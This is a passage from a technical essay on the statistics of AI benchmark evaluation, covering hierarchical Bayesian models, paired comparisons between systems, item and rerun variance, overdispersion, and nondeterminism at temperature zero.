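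The tester has to check whether the chains have explored the whole posterior. Testers usually run several chains from different starting points and compare them with R-hat, a statistic that is close to 1 if the chains agree. Successive draws are correlated, so the tester also checks the effective sample size, the number of independent draws that would be equally informative. Divergences are warnings that the sampler could not follow the shape of the posterior accurately. They often occur where a standard deviation is close to zero and the effects it governs are squeezed together. One remedy is to sample each effect from a standard normal distribution and then multiply it by the standard deviation.

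Chains can converge even when the model fits the data poorly. In a posterior predictive check, the tester simulates new results from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. If the real systems get the same result on every attempt at most tasks and the simulated systems rarely do, the model misrepresents how results vary. In a prior sensitivity check, the tester repeats the analysis with other reasonable priors, such as half-normal distributions with half and twice the scale. If a conclusion changes, it depends on the prior as well as the data.

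### Partial pooling and the spread of abilities

A hierarchical model also estimates each system's ability. It could use only the system's own score (no pooling), or give every system the overall average (complete pooling). In fact it does something in between, called partial pooling:

estimate = w × own score + (1 − w) × average of all systems

w = variance between systems / (variance between systems + squared standard error of the score)

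Suppose that systems average 64%, with a true standard deviation of 3 points between them, and that one system scores 72% with a standard error of 4 points. Then the weight on that system's own score is w = 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, and the estimate is 64 + 0.36 × 8 = 66.9%. With a standard error of 1 point, w would be 0.9 and the estimate 71.2%. Moving scores towards the average in this way, called shrinkage, reduces the error of the estimates on average. But it relies on exchangeability, so if the tester has good reason to expect a new system to be far stronger than the others, shrinking its score towards theirs will probably make the estimate worse.

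Without shrinkage, the fitted abilities spread more widely than the true ones. Each fitted ability is the true ability plus an estimation error, so the variances add up:

variance of fitted abilities = variance of true abilities + mean squared standard error

Stanford AIMS Lab corrects the variance of fitted abilities by subtracting their mean squared standard error. In a Rasch model with known item difficulties, the standard error of an ability is 1/√(sum of p(1 − p) over the items), where p is the chance of a correct answer. For a system with a 50% chance on each of 100 items, it is 1/√25 = 0.2. If the true abilities have a standard deviation of 0.30, the fitted ones will have a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.04) = 0.36. With 1,000 items, the fitted standard deviation would be 0.31. If the systems instead had a 95% chance on each of the 100 items, the standard error would rise to 0.46,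 and about 70% of the variance in fitted abilities would be error.

Shrunken abilities, by contrast, vary too little. In the example with 100 items and a 50% chance on each, w is 0.09/0.13 = 0.69, and the standard deviation of the shrunken abilities is 0.25, below the true value of 0.3. A tester who wants to know how much systems differ should therefore use the estimated variance component, not the spread of either list.

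The spread between checkpoint scores is inflated in the same way. In the worked example, the rerun noise of a single run would raise the observed standard deviation between checkpoints from 1 point to √(0.0001 + 0.0002) ≈ 0.017, or 1.7 points.

### Few checkpoints and the role of the prior

The three checkpoints that scored 63, 64 and 65 have an observed standard deviation of 1 point, but the true value could be very different. If checkpoints are independent and normally distributed, (n − 1) × observed variance / true variance follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. This gives the following intervals for an observed standard deviation of 1 point:

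| Number of checkpoints | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 points |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 points |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 points |

More items would not narrow these intervals, which already assume that the tester knows each checkpoint's accuracy exactly. Only more checkpoints would.

Studies often include few systems as well. Uppadhyay and colleagues tested seven models and attributed 66.7% of the variance on understanding tasks to differences between them. Even if every other component were known exactly, seven independent draws from a normal population would be compatible with a share anywhere from about 45% to 91%. Complicated designs have the same problem. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) decomposed the errors of 16 language models that rated transcripts of mathematics lessons. Their equation crosses transcripts, rubric items, models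 and prompts, so it has 14 random effects and a remainder, but it estimates the variance between rubric items from only seven items.

A prior can help by ruling out absurd values. The table below shows the Bayesian 95% intervals for the same three checkpoints under different priors for the standard deviation:

| Prior for the standard deviation | 95% interval from 3 checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Flat (all positive values equally likely) | 0.63 to 45 points |
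| Half-normal, scale 2 points | 0.57 to 3.5 points |
| Half-normal, scale 0.5 points | 0.46 to 1.3 points |

The flat prior treats a standard deviation of 40 points as just as likely as one of 1 point, and three checkpoints are too few to correct that. A scale of 2 points might be reasonable if similar training runs have seldom differed by more than a few points. The prior then adds information from those earlier runs, but none about this system's checkpoints. With a scale of 0.5 points, the upper end of the interval is about as tight as it would be with 30 checkpoints, even though the tester has only three. A tester who reports such an interval should therefore also report the prior and the number of checkpoints.

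### HiBayES

HiBayES is a hierarchical Bayesian framework from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present it mainly as a way to analyse evaluations with nested groups of items and few results per group, which is common when each attempt by an agent is expensive. According to its documentation, the *HiBayES* software package works on logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework. Luettgau and colleagues recommend four chains, each with 2,000 warm-up draws and 2,000 to 4,000 draws for the estimates.

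The simplest example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, which answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. In the hierarchical model, the number of correct answers in each domain follows a binomial distribution, and the log-odds of success in the two domains are draws from a normal distribution. The estimated accuracy is 47% in coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% in reasoning (83% to 85%). The raw average over all answers is about 78%, because the reasoning items outnumber the coding items by more than five to one. The hierarchical model's estimate of overall performance is midway between the two domains.

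In Luettgau and colleagues' results, the ordinary 95% intervals (1.96 standard errors on either side) are 47% ± 2.8 and 84% ± 0.9 points, almost the same as the Bayesian intervals. With this many items per domain, partial pooling has almost no effect on the domain scores. They warn that ordinary standard errors may mislead because they are much narrower than the Bayesian intervals, but they are comparing a single standard error with a 95% interval.

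The prior affects the estimated variance between domains. Luettgau and colleagues give the standard deviation between domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 log-odds, so 95% of the prior probability lies below 0.2. The two accuracies are 1.78 log-odds apart, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.26, but with this prior the most probable value is only about 0.35. The prior hardly changes the estimated accuracy in each domain, but it makes domains in general look more alike than these two are. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the priors before fitting, and here those simulations would almost never produce a gap as large as the real one.

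Their most complex example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for agents, with 11,650 attempts by four models. They ran OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort. In their analysis, the log-odds of success depend on the model, the task, its difficulty level and the reasoning effort. Most tasks had success rates near 0 or 1, and a version of the analysis that gave each combination of model, task and effort its own success probability predicted the results better than one that did not. This extra variation serves as the system-by-item interaction. More reasoning effort improved the success rates of both models, except for o1 on the hardest tasks.

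One of the framework's decision rules is unsafe. Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. But a model with very few attempts has a wide interval, which can contain the intervals of much better and much worse models. It is safer to calculate the difference between the two models in every posterior draw and check whether the interval for that difference is narrow and close to zero.

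Other researchers have used HiBayES to combine results. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) compares full evaluation runs of 2,000 trials with the same runs stopped early. For some test configurations, the results alone were inconclusive about whether stopping early had changed the score, so the analysis pools all the configurations in a hierarchical model.

### Intervals for small evaluations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often different kinds of interval contain the true accuracy on small benchmarks. The usual interval, a score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent results are approximately normal. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true accuracies at random and, for each one, simulated 200 sets of results at each benchmark size (3, 10, 30 and 100 items).

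With 100 items, nominal 95% intervals based on the CLT contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer items. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also fell short. The Wilson interval, a standard formula from 1927, and a Bayesian interval with a flat prior on accuracy both performed well even on very small samples. For a system that gets all 20 items right, the CLT interval has zero width, while the Wilson and Bayesian intervals both have a lower bound of about 84%.

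Bowyer and colleagues also simulated two models answering the same items, and benchmarks with grouped items, such as several questions about one passage. In both cases, only the Bayesian methods designed for that data structure had the right coverage at all sample sizes.

However, the design favors the Bayesian intervals. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies from the same flat distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior, which guarantees that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. The result for the Wilson interval is more informative because that interval uses no prior. When they drew accuracies from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the CLT intervals.

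### The case for simpler standard errors

A tester who wants to compare two released models on shared items may not need to estimate variance components. They can subtract one model's result from the other's on each item and take the standard error of the average difference. This method needs no priors, chains or convergence checks. The spread of the differences already includes the interaction and the rerun noise, so the standard error in the worked example is again 2.3 points.

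Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, argues for simpler methods on small samples too, because hierarchical models of right-or-wrong data are hard to fit to them. Arawjo's software, evalstats, selects an interval according to the type and amount of data, based on simulations of tests with fewer than 100 items. Some of its intervals borrow from Bayesian ones, but the user does not have to supply a prior. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues about the bootstrap, but also finds that one Bayesian method for paired results deteriorates beyond about 125 items, so using a Bayesian method does not guarantee good coverage.

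Bowyer and colleagues reply that the CLT works when its assumptions hold, but a tester can rarely tell in advance how many items are enough. The alternatives they recommend do no worse on large benchmarks, and computing them takes almost no compute compared with running the models. This is a good argument for the Wilson interval and simple Bayesian intervals, but a weaker one for a model with many random effects, which takes far more work to specify and check.

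Luettgau and colleagues reply that a test comparing two averages cannot separate the effects of models, domains, tasks and repeated attempts, and that averaging over some of them beforehand discards information about their variation. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares the HiBayES models with ordinary intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning effort helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. This stability does not show that the estimates are accurate, because a strong prior also makes estimates less sensitive to the amount of data, and nobody knows the true effect on a real benchmark.

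The choice of method depends mostly on what the tester needs to know. If the goal is to compare training recipes, and there are several independently trained models per recipe and equal numbers of items, the tester can simply average each model's results and treat those averages as the data. A hierarchical model becomes worthwhile when the results are unbalanced or the tester has to decide whether to pay for more items, more evaluation runs or more training runs.

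## Item variance when systems answer the same questions

The item component measures how far a system's score would move if the benchmark used a different, equally good set of questions. In the worked example, the item variance is 0.10 and the benchmark has 500 items, so a new set would typically be easier or harder by √(0.10/500), or 1.4 percentage points. The new questions might also suit this system better or worse. That adds the system-by-item variance of 0.03 and brings the standard deviation to √(0.13/500), or 1.6 points. For a single system, Wang's "data variance" is the sum of these two components.

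The item component is often large. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing attributes 71.4% of the variance on the log-odds scale to differences between items. Developers often estimate noise from how much a model's score fluctuates during training. Wang points out that this leaves out item variance, because the model answers the same questions each time. A model that always gave the same answers would show no fluctuation, but its score would still change with new questions.

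A tester should leave out the item component when only these exact questions matter. The interaction is left out too, because it now counts as a real difference between the systems. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, notes that the gap between two systems on exactly these items is then a fixed quantity, so there is nothing to test. This holds only if the systems always answer in the same way. Otherwise, chance in the answers remains, and in the worked example it gives the difference between two released models a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.10/500), or 2.0 points. NIST warns that the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the item results divided by √n, makes the intervals for a score on a fixed set of questions too wide, since it includes the variation between items.

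The usual sampling error applies even to very hard tasks, once systems solve some of them and fail others. Some agent benchmarks have fewer than 100 tasks, perhaps because nobody can solve such hard tasks by guessing. Wang does agree that one solution to an important open problem would be convincing on its own.

### The variance of a difference

Let A and B stand for the scores of two systems on an item picked at random. The difference A − B deviates from its mean by A's deviation from its own mean minus B's deviation from its own. Squaring this and taking the average gives:

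Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average product of the two deviations. It is positive if the systems tend to succeed on the same items, and zero if they answer separate, independently drawn items. Averaging the scores over n items divides every term by n. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), which tests whether a model's accuracy has dropped, compares using the same items to measuring the same patients before and after a treatment.

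In the hierarchical model, with one fixed checkpoint per system, the item effect is the only random term that the two scores on an item share, so the covariance equals the item variance. Each system's own variance is the sum of the item, interaction and rerun variances. Substituting these into the formula gives:

Var(A − B) = 2 × (item + interaction + rerun) − 2 × item = 2 × (interaction + rerun)

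When two systems answer the same items, subtracting one system's scores from the other's cancels the items' shared difficulty and leaves the interaction between system and item. In the worked example, each system has a per-item variance of 0.23 and the covariance is 0.10, so the correlation is 0.10/0.23 = 0.43. The per-item variance of the difference is 0.23 + 0.23 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.26.

Chance in the answers weakens this correlation because, as Miller notes, the noise in one system's answers is unrelated to the noise in the other's. Miller imagines two systems whose success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. If the tester scores each item by the probability that a system gives to the right answer, the scores have no answer noise, and subtracting item by item halves the variance of the difference, from 1/6 to 1/12. If the tester instead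 samples one answer per item from each system and marks it right or wrong, each system's variance rises to 1/4 while the covariance stays at 1/24. Subtracting item by item then reduces the variance of the difference by only a sixth, from 1/2 to 5/12.

### Shared and separate items

The worked example also has a checkpoint variance, which does not depend on the choice of items. The table compares the error in the difference between two systems when both answer the same 500 items and when each answers its own 500:

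| Source of error | Shared items | Separate items |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0 | 0.00040 |
| System-by-item | 0.00012 | 0.00012 |
| Checkpoint | 0.00020 | 0.00020 |
| Rerun noise | 0.00040 | 0.00040 |
| Total variance | 0.00072 | 0.00112 |
| Standard deviation | 2.7 points | 3.3 points |

With separate items, each system would have to answer about 885 questions for the comparison to be as precise as with 500 shared ones.

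A paired comparison uses the item-by-item differences between systems. Kotawala measured how many items pairing saves, using the results of five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four benchmarks. Across the 40 comparisons, a formula that ignores the pairing required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired formula. The ratio ranged from 1.33 to 5.39 and was close to 1/(1 − correlation), as the covariance formula predicts for systems of similar accuracy.

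Item difficulty cancels completely only if both systems answer the same items and, as Hardy and colleagues add, each item has the same weight in both scores. Suppose each system in the worked example answers 500 items, but only 400 are shared. The other 100 items on each side add 2 × 100 × 0.10/500² = 0.00008 to the variance, which raises the standard deviation from 2.7 to 2.8 points. Comparing the systems on the 400 shared items alone would remove this added variance, but the interaction and the noise would be averaged over fewer items. The standard deviation would then be slightly higher in this example, at 2.9 points.

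Paired results also show which items produce the gap between two systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the same average difference can come from small gains on most tasks, a few large reversals, or two systems solving different subsets. Suppose system B leads A by two points on 500 right-or-wrong items. If B solves every item A solves plus ten more, the standard error of the difference is 0.6 points, and the lead is over three standard errors. If B solves 60 items that A fails and fails 50 that A solves, the standard error is 2.1 points, and the lead is about one standard error. The tester has to keep the result for every item, because the two scores alone can't distinguish these cases.

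### Crossed and nested models

A crossed model gives each question one item effect, shared by every system that answers it. This shared effect produces the covariance between the systems' scores. A nested model draws a new item effect for each system, as if question 17 for system A and question 17 for system B were different questions, and so sets the covariance to zero. If fitted to the worked example, the nested model would give a standard deviation of 3.3 points for the difference between the two systems' scores, even though both systems answered the same items.

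Leaving out the item effect has much the same result. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) compared six open-weight models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro. The first analysis had a random effect for each subject but none for each question. It gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the difference between two models, close to what it would be if they had answered separate sets of questions. Adding an effect for each question within its subject reduced the standard error to 1.30 points, and ordinary paired tests gave 1.28. Without the question effects, the analysis had included differences in difficulty within a subject in the residual noise, which it treated as independent between systems.

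Before any correction for multiple comparisons, five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly at the 5% level, whether or not the tests were paired. Pairing makes each comparison more precise, but it affects whether a difference is significant only when the gap is near the significance threshold.

### How much of the noise comes from items

Wang measured these quantities on many benchmarks by comparing every pair of systems, more than 100,000 pairs in total. For each pair, Wang calculated the standard error of the item-by-item difference and, if the systems answered each question several times, divided the variance into an item part and an answer part. The item part contains only the interactions, because the difficulty shared by both systems cancels. Wang's main plots leave out pairs whose scores are more than five standard errors apart, since it is already clear which of those systems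 is better.

On most of the benchmarks, the standard error of the difference between two systems was about the same as the standard error of one system's own score:

standard error of A − B ≈ √(p × (1 − p) / N)

Here p is the accuracy of A and N is the number of items. For systems of similar accuracy, the covariance formula gives this result when their scores have a correlation of 0.5. The worked example is close to this, with a variance of 0.26 for the difference and 0.23 for one system. Kotawala's median ratio of 2.15 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.53, so the rule also fits a typical pair of systems in that study.

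Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which two systems of similar accuracy have the same success rate on each item. These rates follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, which puts most items near 0 or 1. Half of each system's variance is then between items and half is within them. Pairing removes the between-item halves, and the two within-item halves that remain add up to one system's variance. This explanation is probably incomplete, because on CRUXEval, a benchmark about predicting what short programs do, the total hardly changed between temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, even though the item part was larger at 0.2 and the answer part was larger at 0.8.

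HumanEval illustrates what pairing and repeated answers can achieve together. Wang gives figures for two systems that each solve about half of its 164 items:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for significance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 points | 8 points |
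| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Used alone, averaging leaves a large error from differences in difficulty between separate sets of questions, and pairing leaves one from chance in the answers. The last column is a fairly weak standard, because a true difference of exactly that size would reach significance only about half the time.

Wang found that answers usually contributed more than items to the variance of the difference between two systems' scores. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, models gave around 1,000 answers to each question, so the split between the two sources is quite precise. The standard error from items was typically less than half the standard error from answers, so items contributed less than a fifth of the variance.

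The contrast is greater on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Wang's website reports results for 150 model versions from training runs:

| Standard error | All sources | Items only |
|---|---|---|
| One version's score | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Difference between two versions | 1.9 points | 0.22 points |

Items account for about two thirds of the variance in one version's score but only about 1% of the variance in the difference between two versions' scores. In the hierarchical model, these figures imply an item variance of about 0.16 and an interaction variance of about 0.001. The interaction variance is small partly because every version failed the same 20% of the tasks, which add to the item variance but contribute nothing to the difference between two versions. It is probably also small because versions of related models learn to solve much the same tasks, so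 a value this small is not a safe assumption for models from different companies.

When the item part is this small, averaging answers helps a great deal. Wang compared the SWE-bench Verified scores of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. A paired analysis with one answer per task put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

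Wang reports some exceptions. When models are close to guessing on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, their results are almost independent, so the standard error of a difference is closer to √2 times that of one system. Two entries on SWE-bench Verified were also exceptions because they used a deterministic filter instead of drawing another answer from the model. All the data come from benchmarks that mark answers as right or wrong, so the findings may not extend to graded scores. Wang also treats the questions as independent, but SWE-bench contains groups of related tasks, and accounting for them would widen the intervals.

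### Whether one error bar per system is enough

Leaderboards usually print a separate error bar for each system, and readers check whether the bars overlap. These bars don't show how correlated two systems' results are, which affects the uncertainty in the gap between their scores. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the same 1,000 language-teaching tasks. GPT 5.4 scored 84.1% (95% interval 83.4% to 84.8%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 83.4% (82.7% to 84.2%), so their intervals overlap. If the two models' results were independent, the 0.7-point gap would be 1.4 standard errors. But Edgell and colleagues also found that models agree on which tasks are easy or hard, so the results are positively correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the gap would be about three standard errors.

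Checking whether confidence intervals overlap is a poor test for a difference between two scores, even when the scores are independent. If both scores have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the scores differ by 3.9 times that error. The difference is already significant at the 5% level at 2.8 times that error if the scores are independent, and at 2.0 times if their correlation is one half. Readers who wait for the intervals to separate will therefore miss many real differences.

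Wang's rule suggests a better bar, since one system's standard error is often about right for the difference between two systems. But Wang also shows that such a bar does not always work. If systems B and B′ give very similar results and both differ greatly from system A, the difference between A and B has a much larger variance than the difference between B and B′.

In an extreme case, three systems answer the same 100 items. A solves the first 50 and fails the rest, B does the reverse, and B′ matches B except that it solves one item B fails and fails one item B solves. All three score 50%, and each score has a standard error of 5 points. But the standard error of the difference is 10 points for A and B and 1.4 points for B and B′. For both comparisons, Wang's rule gives 5 points, and treating the scores as independent gives 7.1.

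With only these three systems, a tester could still choose error bars that work for every pair. If A had a bar of 9.9 points and B and B′ had bars of 1 point, the square root of the sum of two squared bars would be close to the standard error of the difference between any two systems. No set of four bars would work for every pair if a fourth system, A′, resembled A as closely as B′ resembles B. A and A′ would each need a bar of about 1 point to be compared with each other, but those bars would give a standard error of 1.4 points for the difference between A and B, instead of 10.

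Real leaderboards are less extreme, but correlations still vary a great deal within a single ranking. Kotawala examined ten leading open-weight models on the 12,032 items of MMLU-Pro. The correlation between neighbours in the ranking ranged from 0.45 to 0.99. Kotawala's figures imply the following standard errors:

| Neighbours in the ranking | Gap | Correlation | Standard error of the difference |
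|---|---|---|---|
| 3rd and 4th | 0.10 points | 0.99 | 0.06 points |
| 5th and 6th | 1.88 points | 0.45 | 0.47 points |
| 7th and 8th | 0.91 points | 0.90 | 0.20 points |
| 8th and 9th | 0.86 points | 0.75 | 0.32 points |

Wang's rule would give a standard error of about 0.45 points for every row. That is almost exactly right for the fifth and sixth models but seven times too large for the third and fourth. In the last two rows, the gap between the seventh and eighth models is 4.5 standard errors and the gap between the eighth and ninth is 2.7, but Wang's rule would put both at about two. Kotawala requires 2.8, so that a test would detect a true gap of the observed size 80% of the time. Four of the nine pairs of neighbours miss this standard, including the eighth and ninth models, which just miss it.

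A crossed model with a single interaction variance has the same weakness as a single error bar. It assumes every pair of equally accurate systems is equally correlated, so with complete data it gives every difference the same standard error. That figure is an average over the pairs, and it can be far too large for two closely related systems. When two systems have similar scores, the tester should calculate the standard error from their item-by-item differences. Miller recommends publishing these paired standard errors and the correlations alongside the scores. If a leaderboard releases its item-level results, readers can calculate both for any pair.

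## Variance between repeated runs

When two systems answer the same items, the items' shared difficulty cancels, but chance in the answers remains. Testers often use "run noise" to mean both this chance, called rerun noise in the worked example, and a different effect, the run shift. With rerun noise, a system may get an item right in one run and wrong in the next, regardless of what happens on the other items. A run shift raises or lowers the results on all the items in a run together. It could come from a server fault that cuts off many answers on one day, or from example questions that the tester picks once per run and puts in front of every item.

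For a run of N items, the two contributions are:

variance of one run's score = run shift + rerun noise / N

The table uses the rerun noise of 0.10 from the worked example and assumes a run shift with a standard deviation of one point:

| Items | Standard deviation from rerun noise | From the run shift | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point | 3.3 points |
| 500 | 1.4 points | 1.0 point | 1.7 points |
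| 10,000 | 0.3 points | 1.0 point | 1.0 point |

More items reduce only the rerun noise. More runs reduce both, because averaging K runs divides each variance by K.

An evaluation with a single task can't reduce variance by averaging over items. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents on one task, with many repetitions of each combination of agent and model. Picking the best of a few attempts was enough to get a good program, but ranking the combinations took tens of runs.

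### Two ways to estimate rerun noise

Suppose that a system has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 items right, and that it answers them all five times. There is no run shift. Each run's score then has a variance of 0.25/100 = 0.0025, or a standard deviation of 5 points. A tester who doesn't know this can estimate the variance in two ways:

- Calculate the variance of the five run scores.
- Calculate the variance of the five answers to each item, average it over the items, and divide by 100.

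Both estimates are right on average, but the first is far less precise. Wang simulated this case 10,000 times and found that the first estimate's own variance was about 500 times larger. The exact factor follows from a standard formula. If K independent values come from a distribution with variance σ² and fourth central moment μ₄ (the average fourth power of the distance from the mean), then:

variance of the sample variance = (μ₄ − σ⁴ × (K − 3)/(K − 1)) / K

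For a single item, every answer is 0.5 away from the mean, so σ² is 1/4 and μ₄ is 1/16, the same as σ⁴. The formula then reduces to 2σ⁴/(K(K − 1)), which is 0.00625 for five answers. Averaging the estimate over 100 items divides this variance by 100. Dividing the averaged estimate by 100 divides its variance by another 10,000, which leaves 6.25 × 10⁻⁹.

For a run score, the variance is σ²/N and the fourth central moment is (3 − 2/N) × (σ²/N)². The formula now gives (σ²/N)² × (2/(K − 1) − 2/(NK)), or 3.1 × 10⁻⁶. Dividing one result by the other gives:

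ratio = NK − K + 1 = 500 − 5 + 1 = 496

The first method uses only five numbers, while the second uses 100 sets of five. In 95% of cases, the first method's estimate of the standard deviation of a run's score would fall between 1.7 and 8.3 points, and the second's between 4.8 and 5.2.

The second method works best when the system has a 50% chance of answering each item correctly, because the spread of five answers to such an item can't be far above its true value. If the chance were 90% on every item, the same calculation would give a ratio of about 34. That is still a large gain, and it only requires keeping the result for each item.

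Testers often report the spread of a few run scores. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and software tools, reports three full runs each of two models. The standard deviation was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. With three runs, the true values could be from about half to six times these figures, so the results don't show that GPT-5.4 is less consistent than Kimi 2.6.

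The pooled method also needs few runs in practice. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* used it to estimate the intraclass correlation from two runs on half of its programming problems, then compared the result with the other half. The estimates were off by 0.10 to 0.11 on average. With all five runs, the error was still 0.08 because the two halves contained different problems.

However, the pooled method gives the variance of a run's score only if the answers to different items are independent. A run shift breaks this assumption. It adds its full variance to the spread of the run scores, but the pooled method divides that variance by the number of items, along with the rerun noise. The difference between the two estimates therefore measures the shift, but it is only as precise as the less precise estimate. In the 500-item example, a shift of one point raises the variance of the run scores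 from 0.0002 to 0.0003. A tester would need about 75 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase at the 5% level.

### Small repeat effects and large answer noise

*ReasonBENCH* has more runs than most studies, with up to 30 repeats of each configuration. It covers six tasks and tests ten reasoning strategies on one model and 12 models with one simple prompt. Its analysis attributes variance in item scores first to benchmarks and systems, then to items, interactions between systems and items, whole repeats, and finally the amount of text generated. Repeats account for 1.2% of the variance among strategies and 0.6% among models, while 24.8% and 26.7%, respectively, remain unexplained.

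These figures don't necessarily contradict Wang's finding that chance in the answers usually contributes more than the choice of items to the difference between two systems. Most of the answer noise in *ReasonBENCH* falls in the unexplained quarter of the variance rather than in the repeat effect. The percentages are also shares of a total that includes item difficulty and differences between benchmarks, which cancel when two systems answer the same items.

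A repeat effect that accounts for about 1% of total variance can still matter for a benchmark score, because adding items doesn't reduce a shift that affects a whole run. Right-or-wrong scores have a variance of at most 0.25, so 1.2% of the total is at most 0.003, or a standard deviation of at most 5.5 percentage points between runs. Differences between runs also affect rankings. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, the best strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs, and the best model beat its nearest rival in 88%.

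Part of the repeat effect is probably leftover answer noise. The tasks have 50 to 109 items, so lucky and unlucky answers don't cancel completely within a run. If 25% to 30% of the variance is answer noise, averaging over 50 items reduces it to 0.5% to 0.6%. That could explain the whole repeat effect among models, but only about half of the effect among strategies. Some strategies' scores may therefore shift across a whole run for reasons other than answer noise, although *ReasonBENCH* doesn't identify a cause.

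In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, results on individual items also vary between runs while the total stays stable. Its overall index runs from 0 to 100 and combines automatic checks of the finished work with judges' grades. In five runs of the model GLM-5.1, 15 of the 32 test cases passed the automatic check every time, one always failed, and the other 16 varied. Yet the index had a standard deviation of only 0.94 points. A developer who wants to know whether the agent will complete a particular job would learn more from the 16 unstable cases, because the small spread of the index is a poor guide to any one of them.

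### Variation beyond the binomial

If a system answers an item K times and has the same chance p of being correct each time, the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution with variance Kp(1 − p). Results with a higher variance than this are overdispersed.

Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (2026), looked for overdispersion on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents that use software tools. They started from a Rasch model and replaced its binomial distribution with a beta-binomial one, which adds a step:

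1. Ability and difficulty determine an average success rate μ for the system on that item.
2. The actual success rate p is a draw from a beta distribution with mean μ and concentration κ.
3. The K answers are independent draws that are each correct with probability p.

The number of correct answers then has the variance:

K × μ × (1 − μ) × (1 + (K − 1)/(κ + 1))

With a very large κ, p is always close to μ and the distribution is almost binomial. With a small κ, p is often close to 0 or 1. For ten answers and a μ of 0.5, the binomial standard deviation is 1.6 correct answers. A κ of 1 raises it to 3.7, because the system gets many items right nearly every time and many others wrong nearly every time.

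The beta-binomial model fitted markedly better on both benchmarks. The order of the systems hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard analyses had substantially understated the uncertainty. In *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI systems can rediscover known software vulnerabilities, switching from a binomial to a beta-binomial model also improved predictions of left-out results, by seven times the standard error of the improvement. Letting items differ in discrimination did not improve the predictions further.

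In this model, overdispersion means that a system's answers to the same item agree more often than the Rasch model predicts, because they share one p. The name can wrongly suggest that systems are more erratic from run to run. The extra variation has the same form as the system-by-item interaction, which a plain Rasch model leaves out. It could also come from a temporary fault that affects several attempts at one item, and counts of correct answers alone can't separate these causes. As with the interaction, a tester needs repeated answers to estimate κ.

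The practical danger is treating repeated answers as if they were separate items. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* shows the size of the error with five answers to each of 99 problems. On average, its models got about 80% of the problems right on all five runs or wrong on all five. An interval that treats the 495 answers as independent is therefore too narrow for a claim about new problems. The design effect is the factor by which such grouping multiplies the variance:

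design effect = 1 + (K − 1) × intraclass correlation

With the median intraclass correlation of 0.744, the design effect is 4.0, so the correct interval should be twice as wide, and the measured ratio was 2.05. In simulations, the narrow intervals contained the true accuracy on new problems 60% to 72% of the time, instead of 95%.

For a claim about exactly these 99 problems, the same interval is about twice too wide, because it includes the variation between problems.

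### Temperature zero and fixed seeds

Testers sometimes try to eliminate rerun noise by setting the temperature to zero, but most services that host models still return varying answers. At that setting the model always picks the most probable next token (a word or part of a word), so in theory it gives the same answer every time.

Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces differences between repeated runs at temperature 0 mainly to how servers group requests. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests in one batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order of the additions, which slightly changes the probabilities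 of the next token. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

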